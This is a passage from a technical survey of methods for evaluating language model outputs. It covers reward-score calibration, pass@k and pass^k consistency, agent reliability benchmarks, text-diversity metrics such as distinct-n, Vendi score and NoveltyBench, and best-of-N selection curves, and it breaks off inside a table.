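The subtraction removes only random noise. In *MÖVE*, GPT-4o mini scored the same 200 items ten times for each measure, and its scores for one item had a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. When three different judges scored the same item, the standard deviation was 0.10 to 0.22. Differences in harshness cancel out within a prompt, but a judge's constant preference for rivers would remain in the 0.42 and look like a difference in quality.

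### Why raw reward spreads mislead across prompts

A reward model may separate answers sharply on familiar kinds of prompts and barely at all on others, so a wider spread of reward scores on one of two prompts doesn't necessarily mean that the model answering them is less consistent on that prompt. A narrow spread can mean that the answers are equally good or that the reward model can't tell them apart. In theory, spreads could be compared across prompts, because under the Bradley–Terry model a score difference of 1.0 means a 73% preference on any prompt.

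Balashankar and colleagues used a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness to score 100 answers to each of 10 randomly chosen prompts. They then plotted each answer's score against its rank among the 100 answers to the same prompt. If the scores worked like percentiles, the points for every prompt would lie on the same diagonal line. On most prompts the points were far from that line, and the distance varied by prompt, so the same score could go to a top answer on one prompt and a middling answer on another.

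The researchers call this miscalibration. That seems a little harsh, since Bradley–Terry training doesn't require scores to behave like percentiles, and the quality of answers really does vary more on some prompts than others. The plot can't separate real differences in quality from quirks of the reward model. To tell them apart, one could collect human ratings of a few answers per prompt and check whether a score difference of 1.0 predicts a 73% preference on each prompt.

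They fix this by replacing each answer's score with the share of the model's own answers to the same prompt that it beats, counting ties as half. This share preserves the order of the answers and doesn't change when the reward scale is stretched or squeezed. It is also comparable across prompts, which helps when training on many prompts together or pooling them in a correlation. Its precision depends on the number of answers. With 100 answers, the estimated shares are all within 14 percentage points of the true ones at least 95% of the time.

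But ranking discards the information needed to measure consistency. Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every prompt, whether the answers are nearly identical or very uneven. In the example, the reward scores of A5 and the muddled A6 differ by 1.7 and those of A1 and A2 differ by 0.2, yet each pair is one place apart in the ranking.

Standardising subtracts the prompt's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the prompt's standard deviation. This preserves the relative size of the gaps between scores, so A6 is 1.9 standard deviations below the average and A1 only 0.8 above it. However, standardising also gives every prompt the same spread, which magnifies trivial differences when all the answers are about equally good. To compare the consistency of two models, one can instead rank their answers to each prompt in a single list. The model whose answers are more scattered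 through the list is less consistent on that prompt, at least by the reward model's scores.

### All attempts or at least one

When answers are simply right or wrong, consistency has a more direct measure. If a model solves a task with probability $\rho$ on each independent attempt, then

$$P(\text{at least one of } k) = 1 - (1-\rho)^k, \qquad P(\text{all } k) = \rho^k$$

Papers call the any-of-k measure pass@k and the all-of-k measure pass^k. Pass@k suits a user who can recognise a good answer and discard the rest. It is also the highest success rate best-of-N could reach with a perfect scorer. Pass^k suits a user who relies on every answer.

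Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out how to estimate both from $n$ attempts of which $c$ succeeded:

$$\widehat{\text{any}} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{all}} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

These are the shares of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain at least one success, or only successes. With 12 successes in 20 attempts and $k = 5$, they are 99.6% and 5.1%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 7.8% instead of 5.1%. That method is too high on average because it can count the same successful attempt more than once. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes a measure between these extremes, the chance that at least a chosen share of the $k$ attempts succeed. If that share is four out of five, the chance in this example is 31%.

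Both estimates have to be computed for each task and then averaged. Suppose a model always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half. Its average success rate and its all-of-5 rate are both 50%. A model with a 50% chance on every task has the same average, but an all-of-5 rate of 3%. A perfect record can also overstate the true success rate, since 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a rate of about 86%.

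For open-ended answers, the evaluator has to choose a threshold for success, such as a rating of at least 3.5. Random errors by the judge can then greatly lower the all-of-20 rate, which is the share of prompts where all 20 answers succeed. If every answer is good but the judge wrongly rejects 5% of them at random, the rate falls from 100% to 36%.

### Greedy decoding against sampling

In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (NAACL 2025), Song, Wang and colleagues measured how much results depend on sampling. They ran several models on seven benchmarks, once with greedy decoding and 16 to 128 times with sampling at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding usually did better than the average sample, especially on code and mathematics. The main exception was AlpacaEval, a set of mostly simple open-ended requests.

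The choice between greedy decoding and sampling sometimes changed which model scored higher. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2 7B beat Llama 3 8B with greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lost to it with sampling (16.1 to 18.4). Results varied least on benchmarks with short or multiple-choice answers. Larger models' results didn't consistently vary less than smaller models' results, but further training on human preferences reduced the variation on several benchmarks.

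On the code benchmark HumanEval, Yi-1.5 9B's best run beat its worst by 27.5 points, which chance alone probably can't explain. If attempts at different problems are independent, the standard deviation of a run's score can't exceed $50/\sqrt{n}$ points for $n$ problems. For HumanEval's 164 problems, the limit is 3.9 points, but the reported standard deviation for Yi-1.5 9B is 4.9. For the 1,319 problems in the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the limit is 1.4 points, but the reported standard deviation for Llama 3 8B is 2.5. Something, such as a formatting fault, seems to have affected many problems in the same run, so the study may overstate ordinary sampling variation on these two benchmarks.

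The researchers also used two reward models, ArmoRM and FsfairX, to choose among Llama 3 8B's samples. The last column below shows recovery, calculated from their figures.

| Benchmark | Answers per prompt | Greedy | Average sample | Reward models' picks | Perfect selection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) | 16 | 26.8 | 29.2 | 30.0–31.2 | 41.2 | 7–17% |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 32 | 47.8 | 50.7 | 63.1–63.9 | 90.3 | 31–33% |
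| GSM8K (mathematics) | 128 | 67.6 | 64.4 | 84.2–85.7 | 98.3 | 58–63% |
| HumanEval (code) | 128 | 58.5 | 31.8 | 60.4–62.2 | 92.1 | 47–50% |

Song and colleagues emphasise that with perfect selection this small model beats GPT-4 Turbo on three of the four benchmarks. But perfect selection is the same as any-of-k, and on multiple-choice questions it rewards guessing, because 32 guesses will almost always include the right option. In the code results, selection from 128 samples gained about 30 points over an average sample but only 2 to 4 over a single greedy answer, so a study of best-of-N should report the greedy result too.

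### How consistent current agents are

These models are now old. Recent work on consistency mostly concerns agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, so an early mistake can spoil the result. Li, Ko and colleagues (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026) gave models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. Programs checked whether the models had changed the right records and no others.

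Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been close to zero, so it must have been reliable on about half the tasks and failed sometimes or always on the rest. Kimi K3 was nine points behind on average, at 57.4%, but solved just 17.6% of the tasks every time. Qwen3.8 27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time. Some of the variation between runs may come from the simulated customer, which was a language model and could word its replies differently each time.

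Better models and further training seem to improve consistency more than they expand the range of tasks a model can solve. When Li, Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 27B on this kind of task, its average success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, but Milletarì and Kundu found that the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 attempts barely changed. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once in three attempts by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share solved on some attempts but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

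Even strong models are inconsistent on hard tasks. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when they had to pass all three runs of a task instead of at least one. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) had only 18 tasks, in which agents had to rebuild electronic circuits from experiments on their pins. GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on five tasks (28%) and Claude Opus 5.5 on six (33%), and each model's two scores on a task differed by about 15 points on average.

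Two other models in that study, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, had small gaps between runs only because they scored close to zero both times. A consistency figure therefore means little without the average score. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) found the same kind of consistent failure in one category of analytical task, where 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts.

### Dividing the budget

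More attempts at the same tasks can't replace more tasks. If a study runs $M$ tasks $N$ times each, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{q}{N}\right)$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and $q$ is the average variance of a single attempt at one task. Repeats shrink only the second term. Opus 5's average on the office tasks had a standard error of 1.91 points after 20 attempts per task, and a single attempt per task would have given about 2.10. For the less consistent Kimi K3, the same twentyfold effort reduced the standard error from about 2.20 to 1.55.

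Treating every attempt as a separate task hides this limit. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, that mistake made the standard error look almost three times too small. (If only these particular tasks matter, and not others like them, the first term disappears and repeats are enough.)

Scores from a judge add one more layer. *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of an average score over $n$ prompts, with $m$ answers per prompt. For a single judge that scores each answer $K$ times, it reduces to

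$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{nmK}$$

where $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance between prompts. New prompts reduce all three terms, new answers reduce two and repeated judgements reduce one. To estimate average quality with 1,000 judge calls, the best plan is thus 1,000 prompts with one answer each, provided that prompts are cheap to obtain.

That plan can't measure consistency, because doing so takes at least two answers per prompt and some repeated judgements. Suppose each prompt gets 50 judge calls and, as in the earlier example, the variance is 0.42 between answers and 0.40 between repeated judgements of the same answer. Judging ten answers five times each would estimate the variance between answers with a standard error of about 0.24, compared with about 0.19 for judging 25 answers twice each. Averaging over 100 prompts divides both errors by ten. Two judgements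 per answer are therefore usually enough, unless generating an answer takes much more compute than judging it, as it often does with agents.

Assigning judge calls carefully can reduce how many are needed. *CyclicJudge* rotates several judges through the answers so that harsh and lenient ones cancel out, which helps most when calls are few. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes making more calls on the answers whose scores vary most between repeats. However, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), studies of agents often report an average success rate from a single run, which doesn't measure consistency.

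## Measuring how varied the answers are

Some common measures of variety can hardly distinguish fifty answers with different ideas from fifty wordings of the same idea. The simplest measures count repeated words. Others compare how similar whole texts are, or sort the answers into meaning groups, which are sets of answers that offer the user the same thing.

### Repeated words

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. Distinct-n collects all the n-grams in the answers to a prompt and computes

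$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

"Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. "Time is a river" and "Hours flow past like water" contain seven, all different, so distinct-2 is 1. The second pair gets the higher score although both of its sentences express the same idea.

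Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU scores each answer with the other answers as references and averages the results, so a high value means little variety. Compression detects the same kind of repetition. A program such as gzip replaces repeated strings with short pointers, so the more repetition the pooled answers contain, the higher the ratio of their original size to their compressed size.

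*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared such measures on news summaries by six older models. The compression ratio gave much the same information as the slower n-gram counts, but self-BLEU correlated with it only weakly, so the paper recommends reporting both. Compressing the sequence of grammatical tags (noun, verb, adjective) instead of the words detects repeated sentence patterns, and this version found the most differences between human and model writing. None of these measures detects paraphrases.

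### Resemblance between whole texts

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The usual measure of repetition is its average over all pairs of answers,

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

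where $e_i$ is the vector of answer $i$.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that behaves more like a count. It puts the similarities between all $n$ answers into a square table $K$, with 1s on the diagonal, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$. These are non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the pool is spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

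$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

It is 1 when all the answers are identical and $n$ when every pair has a similarity of 0.

Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. For the six metaphors, the nonzero eigenvalues are then the shares of the four groups, 3/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the Vendi score is 3.46. This is the effective number of groups, which means the pool is as varied as one with 3.46 equally common meanings. When the number of equally common ideas doubles, an effective number doubles too, but average dissimilarity rises by less each time. In a large pool, going from four ideas to eight raises it only from 0.75 to 0.875.

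Real embeddings give less clean similarities. For answers to one prompt, a realistic example is a similarity of 0.9 between two answers with the same idea and 0.7 between two with different ideas.

| Six answers | Mean similarity | Vendi score | Effective number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rivers | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Three rivers, weaver, thief, muddled | 0.74 | 2.3 | 3.46 |
| Six different ideas | 0.70 | 2.6 | 6 |

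Both embedding measures rank the pools correctly, but the Vendi score no longer matches the number of ideas, and the mean similarity of the most varied pool still looks high.

### How much models repeat themselves

Jiang and colleagues used mean cosine similarity to test for repetition in Infinity-Chat. For each model and each of the 100 prompts, they averaged the similarity over all pairs of the model's 50 answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of model-prompt combinations and 0.9 in about 44%. Answers from two different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

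For comparison, the researchers paired answers at random from the whole collection, and these pairs had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. These low values make 0.8 look like near-total repetition, partly because most random pairs answer different prompts. One answer might introduce a fictional religion and the other explain what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be more alike than that, however original they were. The researchers note in the caption to the results that the random pairs are only a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. A matched baseline would use answers to the same prompt that either express different ideas or were written by people.

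As a baseline, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity between answers that express different ideas, using answers from 43 of the original models. They separated the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label each answer's core idea. With clustering, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. With the labels, the median was 0.70, and 20% exceeded 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

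Some repetition remains after this correction. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the original same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. That ratio is rough because it relies on a figure of 61.2% from a second run by Jiang and colleagues with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. They describe the figure as a share of pairs, but it seems to be a share of cases based on average similarity, like the 79%, and the two kinds of share aren't directly comparable.

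Nobody has yet collected a usable human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues gathered a small set of answers from paid volunteers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A baseline matters especially for the time metaphors, because people have compared time to a river for thousands of years and might also use that comparison in most of their answers.

The two clusters of time metaphors, the river and the weaver, are partly a product of the method, which plotted the embeddings after reducing them to two dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues instead had a language model label what each answer compared time to. They used 2,150 answers that the original team shared, which came from 43 models rather than the 25 in the plot. The river appeared in 90.2% of these answers, the thief in 4.5%, and weaving in 3.3%.

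They also collected 750 answers from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of these mentioned the river. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2, but this was inflated by 132 answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, 85.1% used the river and the effective number was 1.9. So the models do repeat themselves on this prompt, but around one idea rather than two. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

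Newer models don't seem to repeat themselves less. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 15 open-weight models released from 2024 to 2026, using 25 measures of wording, grammar, layout and content. On those 12 topics, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, close to the original result. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

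Whether different models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. The distance between their answers fell by 10% when the researchers embedded whole answers, which suggests the models were becoming more alike, but rose by 9.6% when they matched the answers sentence by sentence.

### Counting meaning groups

The example's 4 meaning groups, 20% share of matching pairs and effective number of 3.46 all depend on treating the three rivers as the same and the thief as different. Semantic entropy uses logical entailment to make that judgment, which is too strict for metaphors.

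*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as requests for a riddle or a capital city in Africa, and GPT-4o selected the other 1,000 from real user requests.

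The researchers then labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or not and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model. On the other 100 pairs, the classifier agreed with the human label 79% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 points. (An appendix gives 71%, but 79% fits better with the other accuracy statistic the paper reports for the same test.)

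Distinct-k is the number of groups among $k$ answers. The program goes through the answers in order and compares each one with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group where the classifier labels the pair a match, or starts a new group if no pair matches.

Classifier errors push this count towards the middle. Suppose the classifier makes independent errors about 21% of the time in both directions. Ten equivalent answers would then form 2.1 groups on average instead of 1, and ten completely different answers would form 5.4 instead of 10. The published averages range from 1.76 to 6.74, so errors must be rarer than this on clear cases. Even so, a small gap between two models near the bottom of the range may be weak evidence that their variety differs.

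Utility-k adds quality and the user's patience:

$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i\, u_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = p^{\,i-1}$$

The sums run over the $k$ answers. Here $u_i$ is the quality of the $i$-th answer, $d_i$ is 1 if that answer starts a new group and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the chance that the user asks for another answer after seeing one. The weight $w_i$ is therefore the chance that the user reaches the $i$-th answer. Zhang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.8. Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, a pool whose answers all differ and all have quality $u$ gets a score of $u$.

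With the mean human ratings as quality, the order A1 to A6 gives

$$\frac{3.8 + 0 + 0 + 0.512 \times 3.9 + 0.410 \times 4.1 + 0.328 \times 2.1}{3.69} = 2.21$$

The second and third river answers add nothing, and many users have stopped asking by the time the thief answer appears. In the order A5, A4, A1, A3, A2, A6, the three good ideas come first and the score is 2.80. The same pool can get quite different scores depending on the order, so a result for a single prompt means little. Averaging over 1,100 prompts removes most of this effect.

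Zhang and colleagues measured quality with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, and converted its scores to a scale from 1 to 10. On hard prompts in LMArena's test, a version of the same reward model picked the better answer only slightly more often than chance, so the reward model probably introduces a good deal of error into utility-k. Because the scale starts at 1, even a nonsensical answer raises the total if it forms a new group.

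The 2025 results cover 20 models that newer ones have since replaced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.76 distinct answers out of ten, GPT-4o gave 2.88 and the tiny Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74. But Llama's utility was only 2.81 because many of its answers were poor. Gemma 2 2B, another small model, had the highest utility, at 4.63. Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 handwritten prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. Three leading models roughly matched the researchers' variety when the models could see their own earlier answers and had to give a different one.

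NoveltyBench scores for newer leading models are hard to find. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), which collects creativity results for many models, lists NoveltyBench scores for Gemini 2.0 but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. Later papers mostly use the benchmark to test ways of increasing variety. Misaki and Akiba (2025) tested one with DeepSeek-R1 in *String Seed of Thought*, and *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) reports that a prompting method raised GPT-4o mini's distinct count by 28%.

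Some newer evidence comes from other tests. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the variety of people's ideas with that of a model's default output and found a gap roughly twice as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for GPT-4o. Running NoveltyBench itself on current models would be useful, preferably with a better classifier.

### Length, pool size and temperature

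Two sets of answers can get different variety scores only because one set is longer or larger.

| Measure | Effect of longer answers | Effect of a larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | Less varied | Less varied |
| Compression ratio | Less varied | Less varied |
| Self-BLEU | Little effect on news summaries | Less varied, if all the other answers serve as references together |
| Mean similarity | Depends on the embedding model | None on average |
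| Vendi score | Depends on the embedding model | More varied |
| Number of groups | Depends on what counts as equivalent | More varied |

Long texts look repetitive by word counts because they keep reusing common words and phrases. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* scored 500 news articles averaging 452 words, and then only the first three sentences of each, about 76 words. The sum of distinct-1 through distinct-4 was 2.64 for the full articles and 3.04 for the openings, although the same journalists wrote both. The paper concludes that scores aren't meaningfully comparable when lengths differ. Cutting every text to the length of the shortest one fixes this but discards material, and adding a shorter text means recomputing every score.

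A popular correction does less than its name suggests. Expectation-adjusted distinct-n, which *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) uses, divides the number of different n-grams by

$$V^n\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{V^n}\right)^{C}\right)$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $C$ is the total number of n-grams. This is the number of different n-grams to expect if each were a random draw from all the possible ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 words of text, the expected number of different words is 4,877, so the correction changes distinct-1 by only 2.5%. For two-word sequences it changes almost nothing. Real writers repeat "the" and "of" far more often than random draws would, so most of the length effect remains.

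Pool size affects the Vendi score even when no new ideas appear. With a similarity of 0.9 between any two river answers, six rivers score 1.5 and fifty rivers score 2.0. The simplest remedy is to compare pools of equal size. For meaning groups there is also an exact formula, which ecologists call rarefaction. If group $c$ has $n_c$ of the $n$ answers, a random subset of $k$ answers contains on average

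$$\sum_c \left[1 - \binom{n-n_c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

groups. Three of the six metaphors would contain 2.45 groups on average, and that figure is comparable with the count from a pool of three. The term in square brackets is the any-of-k formula for repeated attempts, applied to each group in turn.

Raising the temperature generally raises scores on all of these diversity measures. Part of the increase is real, because the model produces less likely ideas, but at high temperatures part of it comes from incoherent text. Such text scores as varied because it shares few phrases with other answers, has an unusual embedding and belongs to no existing group.

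### Which measures agree with people

A good measure of content should give a different score when an idea changes, but not when only the wording does. *GENIE* (2026) tested measures for this on 100 stories written by language models. The researchers had a language model change one feature of a story at a time, such as the plot or the setting, and paraphrase each story without changing its content. They checked how much each measure's score changed. The table gives some of the effect sizes (the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes).

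| Measure | New setting | New plot | New style | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Compression ratio | 1.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.25 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| GENIE | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Paraphrasing a story changed the compression ratio and the NoveltyBench classifier's results more than any of the three content changes did. The classifier may do better on short answers, since it was trained mostly on answers much shorter than these stories. Cosine distance barely distinguished a new plot from a paraphrase, because each changed it by about 0.01. The paper describes cosine distance as robust to paraphrase because the average change from paraphrasing stayed within a preset margin.

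For GENIE, the paper's own measure, one language model writes about 17 questions per prompt, such as where the story takes place. A second model answers them for each story and rates how similar the answers are to those for a reference set of stories. Each feature gets its own score, so GENIE can show that a story has an unusual setting but a familiar plot. It needs much more computation than an embedding, taking about a minute per story on two graphics processors with a reference set of 50. The test also favors GENIE, because the edits changed the same features that it scores.

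That experiment checks for sensible behaviour, not agreement with human judgments of variety. Qiu and colleagues tested that agreement on 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat. Three people rated how similar the answers in each pair were overall, and three rated similarity in meaning and in form (how the answers were written) separately. The table shows the rank correlations with the ratings of similarity in meaning.

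| Measure | Correlation with perceived meaning |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, matched sentence by sentence | 0.61 |
| BLEU | 0.54 |
| Embeddings of whole answers | 0.42 |

Whole-answer embeddings, the most common choice in studies of repetition, did worst of the three. With only 90 pairs, each correlation has a standard error of almost 0.1, so their ranking isn't certain. The same embeddings had almost no correlation with perceived form (0.14), which depended mostly on whether the answers used lists. Meaning mattered more for people's overall ratings, but form still mattered among pairs with equally similar meanings.

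Embeddings did much better in older validation work. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reran a 2021 test by Tevet and Berant, in which people had labelled small sets of texts as high or low in variety. Sentence embeddings correlated at 0.80 with those labels. The low-variety sets included paraphrases of a single story ending, so they were probably easier to recognise than two similar answers from a current chatbot. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Tevet and Berant also found that embedding measures did worse when differences in wording did not indicate differences in content.

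AI judges can also rate variety, but there is little evidence that their ratings are reliable. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), people and an AI judge compared sets of four answers from two models and agreed on most prompts about which set was more varied. However, people did not favor the baseline model on any of the 18 prompts, so a judge that always chose the other model would have done just as well.

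For a study of one prompt, people can sort the answers into groups by hand. Sorting fifty answers takes perhaps an hour, and having two people do it independently would show how much the number of groups depends on who sorts them. For larger studies, it makes sense to have people label a few hundred pairs of the actual answers as equivalent or not, then choose the measure that best separates the two kinds of pairs.

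### Counting variety only among good answers

Gibberish scores as extremely varied on most of these measures, but no user would benefit from it. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) notes that people don't regard shuffled word order or nonsense words as variety, so a reliable measure shouldn't give them high scores.

People may go further and give less credit for variety when the answers are merely poor. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three raters scored sets of five stories for quality and variety. One of the three methods tested did worse on variety with the raters than on the automatic measure, and the researchers suggest that the raters marked it down because its stories were weak. This complicates the validation studies, because a measure that ignores quality can differ from human ratings even if it measures variety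 perfectly.

Some studies therefore remove bad answers before measuring variety. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, sampled 25 solutions to each mathematics problem and computed distinct-n only over the correct ones. In one of their examples, the model has to fill in the price of a pair of shoes. The most likely token, 20, leads to the right answer, while 30 leads to a wrong one that would have counted as variety without the filter.

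But filtering brings back the problem of pool size. Fewer answers are correct at high temperatures, and distinct-n tends to rise as the pool shrinks, so a model could look more varied because it failed more often. Computing distinct-n on the same number of correct answers at every temperature avoids this.

Open-ended answers need a quality threshold instead. Dropping metaphors rated below 3.5 removes only the muddled one. This lowers the number of groups from 4 to 3 and the effective number from 3.46 to 2.59, and raises the share of pairs in the same group from 20% to 30%.

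If answers are filtered by a proxy score, its errors affect the measured variety. A cutoff at a reward score of 1.0 would remove the muddled metaphor but also the thief, which people like best, leaving only two groups. A lenient cutoff that removes only clear failures is safer. *GENIE* discards stories that a reward model scores below 2 out of 5 for coherence. Utility-k avoids a cutoff by weighting each new idea by its quality, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) extends this to answers from several models. But these weights also come from a reward model, so an original answer that it underrates counts for too little.

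## Choosing how many answers to sample before selection stops helping

Sampling more answers gives best-of-N more good ones to choose from, but also more bad ones that the scorer might overrate. A best-of-N curve shows the average quality of the chosen answer for each value of $N$. It usually rises quickly and then flattens. Sometimes it falls, and then extra sampling uses more compute and gives worse answers.

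### Estimating the curve from one pool

Estimating the curve doesn't require a fresh pool for every $N$. A pool of $K$ answers with scores and reference labels contains many smaller pools, and the estimate is the average result of selection over all of them. The method dates from OpenAI's WebGPT project of 2021, and a counting formula makes it unnecessary to list the subsets. Rank the answers from the lowest score (1) to the highest ($K$), and let $r_{(j)}$ be the quality of the answer at rank $j$. That answer wins if it is in the subset and the other $N-1$ answers all rank below it, so

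$$\hat V_N = \sum_{j=N}^{K} \frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{K}{N}}\, r_{(j)}$$

The six metaphors form 15 pairs. A1 wins five of them, A2 four, A3 three, A4 two, A5 one and A6 none, which gives an average rating of 3.76 for best-of-2.

| $N$ | Selection by reward score | Perfect selection | By reward score, without A6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 3.82 |
| 2 | 3.76 | 3.90 | 3.73 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 3.98 | 3.73 |
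| 4 | 3.74 | 4.03 | 3.76 |
| 5 | 3.77 | 4.07 | 3.80 |
| 6 | 3.80 | 4.10 | – |

Nearly all the gain comes at $N = 2$, because the muddled answer A6 loses to any answer it is paired with. Without A6, selecting by reward score never beats picking at random.

If several answers tie, each is equally likely to be selected. If $L$ answers score below the tied group and $E$ answers score at or below its level, the selected answer comes from the group with probability $\left[\binom{E}{N} - \binom{L}{N}\right]/\binom{K}{N}$, and its expected quality is the group's average. For the judge that scored A1 to A5 at 85 and A6 at 40, the curve rises to 3.82 at $N = 2$ and stays there.

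Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that a best-of-N curve can't change direction more often than quality does as scores rise. The curve can therefore fall only if some higher-scored answers are worse than lower-scored ones. From the lowest score to the highest, the metaphors' ratings are 2.1, 4.1, 3.9, 3.7, 3.6 and 3.8. They rise, fall and rise again, and so does the curve.

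The estimate is least precise when $N$ equals the pool size $K$. There is then only one subset per prompt, so each prompt's result depends on a single answer, and the estimate is reliable only when averaged over many prompts. A curve that is still rising at $N = K$ may turn down later. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating beyond the pool size, because a defect in the top 1% of scores has little effect until $N$ approaches 100.

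### What to expect if errors are well behaved

The idealised case behind the rule that recovery equals the within-prompt correlation also predicts the whole curve. If scores and quality are jointly normal within a prompt, with correlation $\rho$, and quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average gain over a random pick is

$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\, m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table assumes that $\sigma$ is 0.5 rating points and uses a correlation of 0.27, the figure from Landesberg's main test.

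| $N$ | $m_N$ | Gain at $\rho = 0.27$ | Gain from perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.34 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.44 | 1.62 |

Going from 4 answers to 16 adds 0.10 points, but gaining another 0.10 takes 100 answers. Doubling the gain from best-of-4 would take about 32 answers, or a scorer with twice the correlation. Improving a weak scorer is therefore often more efficient than sampling more answers.

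In this model, if $\rho$ is positive, an answer's expected quality rises with its score, so the curve never falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the same point about normally distributed noise and concluded that the falls in their experiments must have had another cause.

### When quality falls

Sampling more answers makes the selected answer worse only if the scorer's errors are concentrated among the high scores. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are good and the rest are bad. Scores for each group follow a bell curve, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for good answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for bad ones. Good answers score higher on average, but bad answers' scores vary more, so bad answers produce most of the extreme scores. Among answers scoring 1, 84% are good. The share falls to 66% at a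 score of 3, 28% at 4, and 3% at 5.

| $N$ | Chance that the chosen answer is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
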